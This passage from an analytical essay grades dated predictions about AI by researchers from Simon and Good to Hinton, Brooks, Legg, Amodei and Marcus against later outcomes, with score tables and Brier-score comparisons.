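The second prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon and Newell already had a program that found proofs, but for theorems that people had proved before. No computer had met the prediction by 1967. On a lenient reading, one did in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that people had posed in the 1930s. The prediction was therefore at least 29 years late, and later still on a stricter reading of "discover" and "important".

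The third prediction was that a computer would compose music that critics would accept. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and a "competent judge" had told Simon that the results were aesthetically interesting. The prediction had almost come true when he made it if judged generously, but it failed if judged strictly. It can't be scored fairly without agreement about which critics count.

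Finally, Simon and Newell expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs. They were right about the direction, as many psychologists began to describe the mind as a processor of information during the 1960s. But most theories in psychology did not take either form in 1967, and most still don't. Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980 also failed, which brings the number of failed predictions he made or helped make to four.

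### Dates for human-level AI

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. He is best known in AI for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine good enough to design better machines sets off a rapid series of improvements. Muehlhauser collects four of his forecasts. Good's 1959 forecast about a "really useful artificial brain" is too vague to score. In 1962 he predicted that the intelligence explosion would happen in 1978.

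He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only a million of those years to develop the human form, so the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, building a machine equivalent to a baby would be mostly a matter of money. A baby Newton would cost only slightly more, and people could educate it and ask it to design its successor. He estimated the price at about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten.

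In 1962 Good forecast an intelligence explosion in 1978. It had not happened by December 2026, so the forecast was at least 48 years too early. In 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person, was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which lengthened the expected wait from 16 years to 24. This revision was in the right direction but far too small, since even 2004, the last year of his new range, was at least 22 years too early.

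In 1967, Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, or by 1997. He said few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, but in 1997 most still were. People can debate whether the prediction has come true even now, but nobody could reasonably say it had before the language models of the 2020s, so it was at least 23 years late. This is the only prediction of his that can be scored, leaving out his 1961 remark and the disputed *Life* quotation.

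John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, was probably as hopeful as Minsky at first. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. This is a secondhand account of a goal, so it does not count as a prediction. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", in that order, and that it would take five to 500 years. A year later he gave the same range for domestic robots.

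McCarthy's 1977 range of 5 to 500 years is very unlikely to prove wrong, since it runs until 2477, but it is of little use for planning. Its midpoint is around 2230. If 5 to 50 years is as likely as 50 to 500, the median date is 2027, which looks shrewd at the moment. McCarthy probably did neither calculation. He seems to have meant that nobody knew, which was a better answer in 1977 than the dates his colleagues had given.

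### The doubters

In 1961 several of these people met on a panel. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, had opened his lecture by saying he was no expert on computers, and then described what the programs of the day could not do. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. He doubted that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. Minsky had set no deadline for these bets, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait for Minsky to win them and whether he would live to see it.

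Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel and placed himself a little closer to the optimists than Pierce did. He accepted that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but only if people could describe the brain exactly, which they could not. He thought pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, whose individual components have no simple, describable function. This describes modern neural networks well, although they run as software on chips whose components do have such functions.

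Shannon made two predictions with time limits. In 1961 he called it "almost certain" that within a decade new components would shrink circuits as dramatically as the transistor had. He was right; by 1971 Intel was selling a whole processor on one chip. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect many spectacular results from simulating nerve cells "within the next decade or two", unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. He was right again, but a forecaster who always predicts no change would also have been right. Simulating nerve cells was the approach that eventually succeeded, and Shannon did call it important, with "a long-range future".

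He also warned that forecasters are usually too conservative, because they extrapolate linearly while technology grows exponentially. The warning is surprising from the most cautious of the AI pioneers, but it fits his record. He was confident about hardware, which had a trend he could extend, and more reserved about intelligence because it had no such trend.

In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, tried to describe the period before machines could think for themselves. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before AI alone could do much problem solving of military significance. Licklider reckoned this left about five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His forecast of dates was hardly better than McCarthy's, but he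 predicted the division of work very well. He expected people to set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results while computers did the routine parts, which is roughly how scientists used computers for the next half century.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, does not count as an eminent researcher here, but he wrote the most substantial critique of the period. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, argued that programs following explicit rules solved simple problems by methods that would not work on hard ones. He thought that people rely on a sense of what matters in a situation instead of working through all the possibilities, and that nobody knew how to write that sense down as rules.

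Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the time. Histories of AI disagree about his report, and Muehlhauser first suspected that Dreyfus's critics were correct. After reading the report, he found it right on most points and for roughly the right reasons. He says that reading it fifty years later, knowing how things had turned out, may have coloured his view. But the later history of the field supports this view. By the late 1970s, AI researchers were themselves complaining that their demonstrations did not extend to larger problems.

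Taken literally, Dreyfus's claims about what a "digital computer" could not do have failed, since digital computers now translate, recognise images and hold conversations. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus usually meant a digital computer programmed in the style of the 1960s, but in chess even that narrower claim failed. Dreyfus thought that counting out moves could never be enough, because the possibilities multiply too fast, yet Deep Blue won largely by counting out moves very fast. In 1965, his scepticism was a good guide to the next twenty years, but over sixty years it was not. These claims had no deadlines, so they are left out of the hit rate.

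*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five case studies, including Dreyfus and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, and concludes that experts are generally overconfident. The optimists in this section were overconfident, but five cases chosen for their fame cannot establish that experts in general are, and Shannon is a fair counterexample.

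### Whether the famous voices were typical

The first survey of the field dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said in 20 years or less, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50.

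The deadlines for the first two groups were 1992 and 2022. The first group was plainly wrong. The second was also wrong, unless one counts the chatbots of late 2022 as having adult human intelligence, which would be hard to justify. The largest group was right, since its prediction required only that such machines not exist by 2022.

In 1972, Minsky's deadline of 1997 was 25 years away. If the middle group's answers were evenly spread, about a third of the respondents expected human-level machines before that date and two thirds after it, with a median of about 2013. Good's central date of 1994 gives much the same split. So both men were more optimistic than most of their colleagues, but a sizeable minority agreed with them. Simon's date of 1980 was only eight years away and must have looked extreme.

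This comparison is probably unfair to the optimists of 1957, because the mood had changed by 1972. In 1966 an official committee in the United States found no prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cut off the funding. A survey taken in 1960 might have produced earlier dates, but none exists, and Muehlhauser knows of no survey on the question before 2005 other than Michie's. Michie's respondents do not seem to have given probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

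There is only indirect evidence of what computer scientists thought about AI before 1972. Shannon recalled a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged them from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already close to thinking. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and only five of the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' cleaned-up collection come from the earliest AI scientists. Sceptics may have had less reason to write down their views.

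### The 1980s boom and Moravec's curves

The second wave of enthusiasm for AI, in the early 1980s, produced hardly any failed predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists to one narrow job. Researchers had found general problem solving very hard during the 1970s, and many turned to these smaller tasks, where companies could soon see a return. A company could make money from an expert system without anybody believing it was a step towards a human mind. R1, for example, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use by 1988. Over the same decade, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

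Many senior researchers tried to temper expectations during the boom. Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank said in 1984 that expert systems mostly used programming techniques about twenty years old, which cheaper computers had made practical. In the same year, a panel of AI scientists coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared would follow the hype. They had lived through the first round of disappointment, and the slump came at the end of the decade. The boom therefore provides little evidence about whether scientists can forecast human-level AI, because few of them were trying to forecast it.

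Muehlhauser reports that the collection contains just three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where machines would match an estimate of the human brain's. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the job of the retina and scaled that up to the whole brain, which gave about ten trillion calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

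Moravec's first date was, if anything, cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about the speed he predicted for roughly $5 million. Neither that machine nor the much faster ones of 2010 could think. Moravec could forecast the hardware because he had decades of measurements to extend. He had no comparable measurements for software, and his figure for the computing power needed to match a brain is still only an estimate. Turing and Minsky had made the opposite mistake of supposing that the hardware of the 1950s was nearly good enough and that the rest was programming.

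### The scores

Seven of the claims below concern progress in AI, have a deadline that has passed, and have a clear verdict. All seven were wrong. Whether one assumes 90% or 60% confidence, their Brier scores are worse than if every claim had been given a 50% probability. Predicting "no change" every time would have been right on all seven. But the claims come from only five people, and Simon contributed to four of them, so they are far from seven independent tests of expert judgement. On the two hardware predictions, the experts were right and "no change" would have been wrong.

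Each figure in brackets is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. "At least" marks events that had not happened by December 2026 or whose date depends on a lenient reading.

| Speaker and year | Claim | Deadline | Verdict | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer with 10⁹ binary digits of storage holds interrogators to 70% accuracy after five minutes | 2000 | Wrong | About 25 years late (1.5); storage up to 6,500 times too low |
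| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Wrong | 30 years late (4) |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Wrong | At least 29 years late (3.9) |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics accept a computer's music | 1967 | Unscorable | No agreed critics |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories take the form of programs or statements about them | 1967 | Wrong | At least 59 years late (6.9) |
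| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong | At least 46 years late (3.3) |
| Licklider, 1960 | People and computers work as partners for "10 or 500" years before machines think alone | About 2465 | Open | Range too wide to be useful |
| Shannon, 1961 | New components shrink circuits as the transistor did | 1971 | Right | None |
| Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978, later 1994 ± 10 | Wrong | At least 48 years late (4) |
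| Shannon, 1963 | No spectacular results from simulating nerve cells | 1983 | Right | None, but "no change" does as well |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | 1997 | Wrong | At least 23 years late (1.8) |
| McCarthy, 1977 | An intelligent machine in five to 500 years | 2477 | Open | Range too wide to be useful |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million computer does ten trillion calculations a second | 2009 | Right | About six years early |
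| Moravec, 1988 | A $1,000 computer does the same | 2030 | Open | Not yet due |

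## Predictions since 2000 and their outcomes

Eminent researchers began putting dates on their predictions again after 2012, when deep learning (neural networks with many layers) started to beat other methods of recognising images. Many of the newer claims concern products and jobs, which are easier to check than human-level AI. But researchers now hedge more than Simon or Minsky did, and the scoring rules exclude claims hedged with "could" or "maybe".

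### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his 2016 remark about radiologists at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. He predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists by November 2026 at the latest, and said people should stop training radiologists immediately.

The closest test of the forecast is Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases that a laboratory at Ashoka University in India gives to doctors and AI models. In September 2025, qualified radiologists got 83% of the diagnoses right, trainees 45% and the best model about 30%. Within three months, a new Google model reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

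The laboratory then changed the scoring to discourage guessing, as The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes. Models now rate their confidence in each answer. A confident answer earns full points if correct and loses as many if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Over 200 cases, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, the leading model was almost as good as the radiologists. Newer models have come out since, so the gap may have been even smaller by November.

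A hospital needs a full written report as well as a diagnosis. *RadMatch* (2026) compares AI-written reports with a fixed template that calls every scan normal. A model beats the template only if it finds more real abnormalities than it invents. Specialised chest X-ray models left few errors for a radiologist to correct. On CT scans, which show the body in cross-section, the models did significantly worse than the template in 38 of 41 runs. Two models beat it on one set of chest scans, with 1.67 and 1.91 significant errors per report, compared with the template's 2.11.

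AI does best on narrow tasks. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic program that measures kidney volume instantly, saving the radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. American regulators have approved more than 1,000 medical AI applications, about three quarters of them for radiology, but most look for only one thing. Gans, citing the writer Deena Mousa, explains that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and that many conditions have too few labelled images to train a reliable program. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says even tools that work can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check which detections are false.

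Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists, without limiting the claim to certain findings or kinds of scan. Ten years later the prediction counts as wrong, but the exam results suggest that he was off by years rather than decades, a much smaller error than those in the predictions of the 1960s.

His advice turned out worse than his forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% when Lohr visited. Gans cites a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and average pay of $520,000, up 48% from 2015. Another survey put pay at $571,000. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over that decade, so most of the 48% is inflation. The unfilled posts are therefore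 better evidence of a shortage than the salaries.

Specialist training takes five or six years, so if American hospitals had followed the advice starting in 2017, they would now be missing around five years of graduates, or some 5,000 radiologists. The remaining radiologists would also have had more work, since caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. Their job is different from a radiologist's, but the shortage fits the same growth in scanning.

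Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called it a bad prediction and gave two reasons. One was that doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. The other was that he had misunderstood the job, because he had pictured radiologists as being like a former student of his who had a medical degree, did not particularly like people and spent all day interpreting scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

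Both reasons explain why the jobs survived, but not why the software was late. By a rough calculation, most of the jobs would still exist even if Hinton had been entirely right about the software. Diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time, according to Gans. If AI did all of it, and the other work grew in line with the number of scans, each radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many scans. With 25% more scans, hospitals would need 1.25/1.5, or 83%, of the radiologists they had before.

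In the same interview, Hinton predicted that AI would replace everyone in call centres, where he thinks demand is less elastic. The interviewer objected that companies now let their staff spend longer on the difficult calls. Hinton gave no date, so the claim can't be scored, but he is again predicting the future of a job he doesn't do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likewise made claims about radiology from outside the field. Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty* quotes him as saying that "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away". Judging by the CT results, the radiologists who objected were right.

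### Brooks's dated list

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has the best record to check. On 1 January 2018 he published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), which covered driverless cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he promised to mark the predictions every year until 2050. He argued that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after the first demonstration, so he mostly predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year.

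Seven such entries about driverless vehicles and robots have passed their dates and come out right. Brooks said, for instance, that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that no laboratory would show a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. Another of the seven, that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, was narrowly right, because Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened one to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. An eighth entry, that no major city would have driverless delivery vehicles before 2023, is only partly right, because the company Nuro started delivering pizzas to some customers in Houston in 2021.

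Predicting "no change" would have been right on all seven, so Brooks earns little credit by that standard. His predictions were still far more useful than the car industry's. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints 20 predictions about driverless cars by executives, collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true.

Brooks also grades his own predictions, and his grading on driverless taxis is inconsistent. Waymo's cars ask remote staff for help when they are unsure. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they stopped at dark traffic lights to request a check, and the backlog of requests left them blocking junctions. Brooks concludes that such cars are not truly driverless. That conclusion bears on his prediction that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point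 before 2032. Waymo says that anyone in more than ten cities can hail a car to go where they want at any hour. Instead of marking this as a miss, Brooks puts it in a category called "hemming and hawing", which he added in 2025 for events that look like the predicted one but in his view fall short of it.

In the summer of 2026 he began counting cars with remote help as driverless for another prediction, that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. The change is unlikely to make that prediction fail, since Waymo is a long way from 50 cities, but applying it to the earlier prediction would make that one wrong by about eight years. He also defends the earlier prediction on the grounds that the cars choose where to pick him up and rarely drop him at his door. An independent marker would probably still say that he expected progress to be slower than it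 was.

The 50-city prediction looks likely to hold, but less so than Brooks thinks. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to quintuple in 2027 to reach 50. According to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), it was already in 14 by September, so it would need to grow about three and a half times by the end of 2027.

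Brooks says that, overall, he was "a little too optimistic". He had expected faster progress on robots that help elderly people out of bed or carry a parcel through the front door. Outside AI, he admits that he did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch Falcon 9. He didn't foresee large language models either, although he claims partial credit for them because he predicted in 2018 that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that had already been published. ChatGPT and similar models took off in 2023 and build on a 2017 paper, so the dates fit his prediction. But language models are a kind of deep learning, as Brooks explains in the same post, so they can hardly count as the next thing beyond it.

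Brooks judges his prediction about conversation more harshly. He predicted that by 2025 people would be using conversational agents that keep long-term context and do not fall into repetitive patterns. He now calls this too optimistic because language models have no real memory of events. But by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier chats, so "partly right" seems a fairer mark. Brooks rates both the taxis and the chatbots lower than most of their users would.

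A prediction he left out also illustrates his method. At the end of 2017, with Bitcoin above $12,000, he nearly forecast when it would fall to $200, but decided against it because he knew nothing about how such currencies are priced.

Brooks ended his long tables of predictions in 2026 because, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the remaining dates are sparse and many technologies have gone in directions nobody expected. He marked seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 early, all in his own favour except one about space tourism, and will report on the remaining 19 as their dates come. He will also follow five new, more loosely worded predictions for the decade to 2036. One says that the dexterity of robot hands in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands", which will be hard to mark if robot hands improve a lot but are still clumsy.

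### Kurzweil's three dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is included only for comparison. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in such detail that Armstrong and colleagues made it one of their five case studies. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 (86%) entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited rated the 2009 predictions much less accurate than Kurzweil had, and the 2019 predictions less accurate still.

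His hardware forecast for 2009 was right. He expected a $1,000 computer to do about a trillion calculations a second, and an ordinary PC with a good graphics card could do that. For 2019 he expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. The best graphics cards at around that price could do about 100 trillion, even at low precision, so his forecast was roughly 200 times too high. Moravec's more cautious forecast of the same trend was more accurate.

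Kurzweil's least accurate predictions were about how many people would use a technology. In 1999, he predicted that people would dictate most of their text by 2009 and that automated driving systems would cover nearly all roads by 2019. Neither has happened yet. But he also predicted that by 2019 people would be starting to form relationships with automated personalities, as companions and even lovers. By then, many people had formed such relationships with the chatbot Replika.

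Ray Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 on it, under much stricter rules than Turing's. Three judges each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. The machine must fool at least two of the judges, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat those of at least two of the people. The bet remains open, though GPT-5's 59% success rate in fifteen-minute games with ordinary interrogators is encouraging for Kurzweil.

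### Legg, Hassabis and Amodei

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, has kept almost the same date for human-level AI for more than 15 years. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast on his blog as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. Its mode, or most likely year, was 2025, and its mean was 2028. Those two figures fix the whole curve. If the logarithm of the wait has mean μ and variance σ², then

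mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 14 years and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 17 years.

Dividing the second by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 17/14, so σ² is about 0.13. The median wait, e^μ, is then about 16 years, so the probability reaches 50% at the end of 2027.

According to jessicata, Legg said in 2025 that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI in the next three years. This was more confident than his 2011 forecast, although the date was the same. The 2011 forecast put about 36% of the probability before the end of 2025. Once those years had passed without human-level AI, it implied only a 33% chance for the next three.

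Legg's claim can't be judged until the end of 2028, and because he gave it a 50% probability, its Brier score will be the same whether or not it comes true. A smaller claim he made in 2011 is more informative. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato came close in May 2022. It was a single network that could caption images, chat and control a robot arm, but it could not hear. The wait was therefore at least 1.3 times as long as Legg predicted, compared with 3 to 7 times for most of the early pioneers. DeepMind was a year old and little known in 2011, so his prediction serves only as a comparison.

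Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that human-level AI was probably three to five years away. By his demanding standard, such a system must be able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity. Proving other people's conjectures doesn't count, so recent results in mathematics don't settle the prediction. He also suggested that AI might help to cure all disease within a decade or so, but he said "maybe", so this can't be scored. In January 2025 he expected the first drug from his company Isomorphic Labs to be in clinical trials by the end of the year, but a year later the company was aiming for the end of 2026.

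Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, which jessicata graded as wrong. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was probably early by months there and by longer in the rest of the economy. He also warned that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, but the word "could" makes this impossible to score. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has since softened the warning, arguing that AI may also expand some kinds of work.

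He has made two larger claims that remain open. In 2025 he thought it "quite likely" that within two or three years AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Anthropic gave an earlier date, late 2026 or early 2027, for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can interface with the physical world. A reader of jessicata's list found the Nobel comparison misleading, because the company described work lasting hours, days or weeks, while a Nobel-level discovery takes years. Somebody should settle what each of these phrases requires before the deadlines pass, or people will argue over them as they did over "90 percent of the code."

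### What language models could not learn

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued in a January 2022 interview that language models would never learn some facts about the physical world, because nobody bothers to write them down. His example was that an object resting on a table moves with the table when you push it. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this from text. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering questions about this example correctly.

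The models could also answer many questions similar to LeCun's. His example was famous by then, so discussions of it in their training data might explain their correct answers about the table, but not their answers to the other questions. LeCun's premise was probably mistaken. People seldom state that objects move with the table beneath them, but they often write about spilled drinks and falling plates, and a model can learn the rule from these consequences. His claim is refuted, but it is not counted in the hit rate because it had no deadline.

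LeCun also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and no later token can repair the damage, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1%, the probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. The algebra is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Models can correct their mistakes, and those that reason at length before answering do so routinely. Longer outputs have often improved the answers.

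In January 2025 he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use models of this kind as the central component of an AI system. At the end of 2026 such models are at the centre of nearly every leading system, so a great deal would have to change by January 2030 for him to be right.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, is much more willing than LeCun to name a date. In March 2024 he predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, price wars, no solution to chatbots' false statements, and no massive advance that year. He was right about the first three. The fourth is debatable, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, and they were a large step forward in mathematics and programming.

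Marcus then agreed a list of ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four in 2025. jessicata marks this as correct, though one reader thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the coding task. The two also have a bet on whether AI will do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus pays $2,000 if it does, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it doesn't.

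At those odds, the bet is weak evidence of what Marcus believes. He comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of AI doing eight tasks is below 20,000/22,000, or 91%, so someone who thought AI would probably succeed could sensibly have taken his side. Brundage needed to be at least 91% confident to expect a profit.

Marcus also predicted that in 2026 domestic humanoid robots would be all demonstration and very little product. That prediction expires at the end of December. Brooks, who has built such robots since 1992, has been saying much the same.

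### Too fast or too slow

The dated claims that failed all came from people who expected change too soon, including Hinton, Hassabis, Amodei and the car executives on Brooks's list. The clearest errors in the other direction are about language abilities, where LeCun was proved wrong within about a year. In 2023, jessicata predicted that AI would still fail at a simple word puzzle, or something close to it, in 2025, and has marked that prediction false.

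In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks attributes the first kind of error to people seeing a burst of research progress and assuming that everything else will move at the same speed. He says research ideas take ten to twenty years to mature, and then produce a burst of improvements every six months or so. Software usually needs another 20 years to spread, hardware takes longer, and changing the whole economy takes more than 50. Driverless cars fit this pattern very well. Brooks first heard a talk in 1987 about a driverless car on a German freeway, and Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of ordinary cars.

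Brooks's argument fits chatbots badly. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its release, because people needed no new equipment or permission to use it. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. But the reader had a point about products that people can start using in a browser.

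The rule that scientists expect abilities too late and deployment too early has exceptions. Hinton predicted both the software's abilities and its effect on jobs too early, and Brooks, whom many readers in 2018 took for a pessimist, was too optimistic about what robots would be able to do. Researchers seem to have underestimated progress where training data were plentiful, as with text and code, and overestimated it where data were scarce or where machines had to deal with physical objects, hospitals and city streets. This pattern is based on fewer than ten people and was identified after the outcomes were known, so it needs testing on new predictions. The sample is also skewed towards high expectations. jessicata found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but pointed out that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from it.

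### The scores

Ten of the claims by eminent researchers below have passed their deadlines and proved clearly right or wrong. Seven of the ten (70%) were right, or 58% if two partly right claims are included and counted as wrong. Brooks made all seven correct claims, and the other researchers made the three wrong ones. If each of the ten claims is assigned a 90% probability, their average Brier score is 0.25, no better than assigning 50% to every claim. At 60%, the score is 0.22.

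A forecast of "no change" would have been right in all ten cases, as it would have been for the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s. It would still be a poor guide to the next ten years. Machines did learn to hold a conversation, write code and reason about tables. Missing these advances doesn't count against the forecast here, but only because few eminent researchers had put a date on them.

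| Speaker and year | Claim | Deadline | Verdict | Error or present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | November 2026 | Wrong | Too fast; nearly level in accuracy on one exam |
| Hinton, 2016 | Hospitals should stop training radiologists | None | Unscorable | Advice; demand for radiologists rose |
| Brooks, 2018 | Seven driverless services or robot demonstrations will not come before a stated year | 2020 to 2025 | Right (all seven) | "No change" does as well |
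| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless delivery vehicles in a major US city before 2023 | 2022 | Partly right | Pizza deliveries in Houston from 2021 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Conversational agents with long-term context in use | 2025 | Partly right | Limited memory |
| Brooks, 2018 | A "next big thing" beyond deep learning emerges | 2027 | Open | Language models arrived on time but are deep learning |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities not before 2028 | 2027 | Open | 14 cities in September 2026 |
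| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | 2031 | Open | Looks about eight years too slow |
| LeCun, 2022 | No language model will learn that objects move with a table | None | Refuted, not counted | Too slow |
| LeCun, 2025 | Nobody sensible builds AI systems around language models | January 2030 | Open | Nearly all leading systems still do |
| Legg, 2025 | Human-level AI, 50% chance | 2028 | Open | Will score 0.25 either way |
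| Hassabis, 2025 | First Isomorphic drug in clinical trials | 2025 | Wrong | Too fast |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI invents major scientific hypotheses | 2030 | Open | Not yet due |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong | Too fast |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2028 | Open | Not yet due |
| *For comparison* | | | | |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations a second | 2009 | Right | None |
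| Kurzweil, 1999 | People dictate most text | 2009 | Wrong | At least 17 years late |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain's calculating speed | 2019 | Wrong | Too slow by a factor of about 200 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Automated driving on nearly all roads | 2019 | Wrong | At least 7 years late |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | People begin to form relationships with automated personalities | 2019 | Right | None |
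| Kurzweil, 2002 | A machine passes a two-hour Turing test | 2029 | Open | Passes at fifteen minutes |
| Legg, 2011 | Proto-AGI | 2019 | Wrong | At least 2 years late |
| Marcus, 2024 | Many GPT-4-level models but no massive advance | 2024 | Partly right | Reasoning models arrived |
| Marcus, 2025 | No system does more than four of ten tasks | 2025 | Right | "No change" does as well |
| Marcus, 2025 | Domestic humanoids are nearly all demonstration | 2026 | Open | Due at the end of December |
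| Marcus, 2024 | AI does fewer than eight of ten tasks | 2027 | Open | Bet at 10 to 1 in his favour |

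## Forecasts of AI in mathematics and what happened

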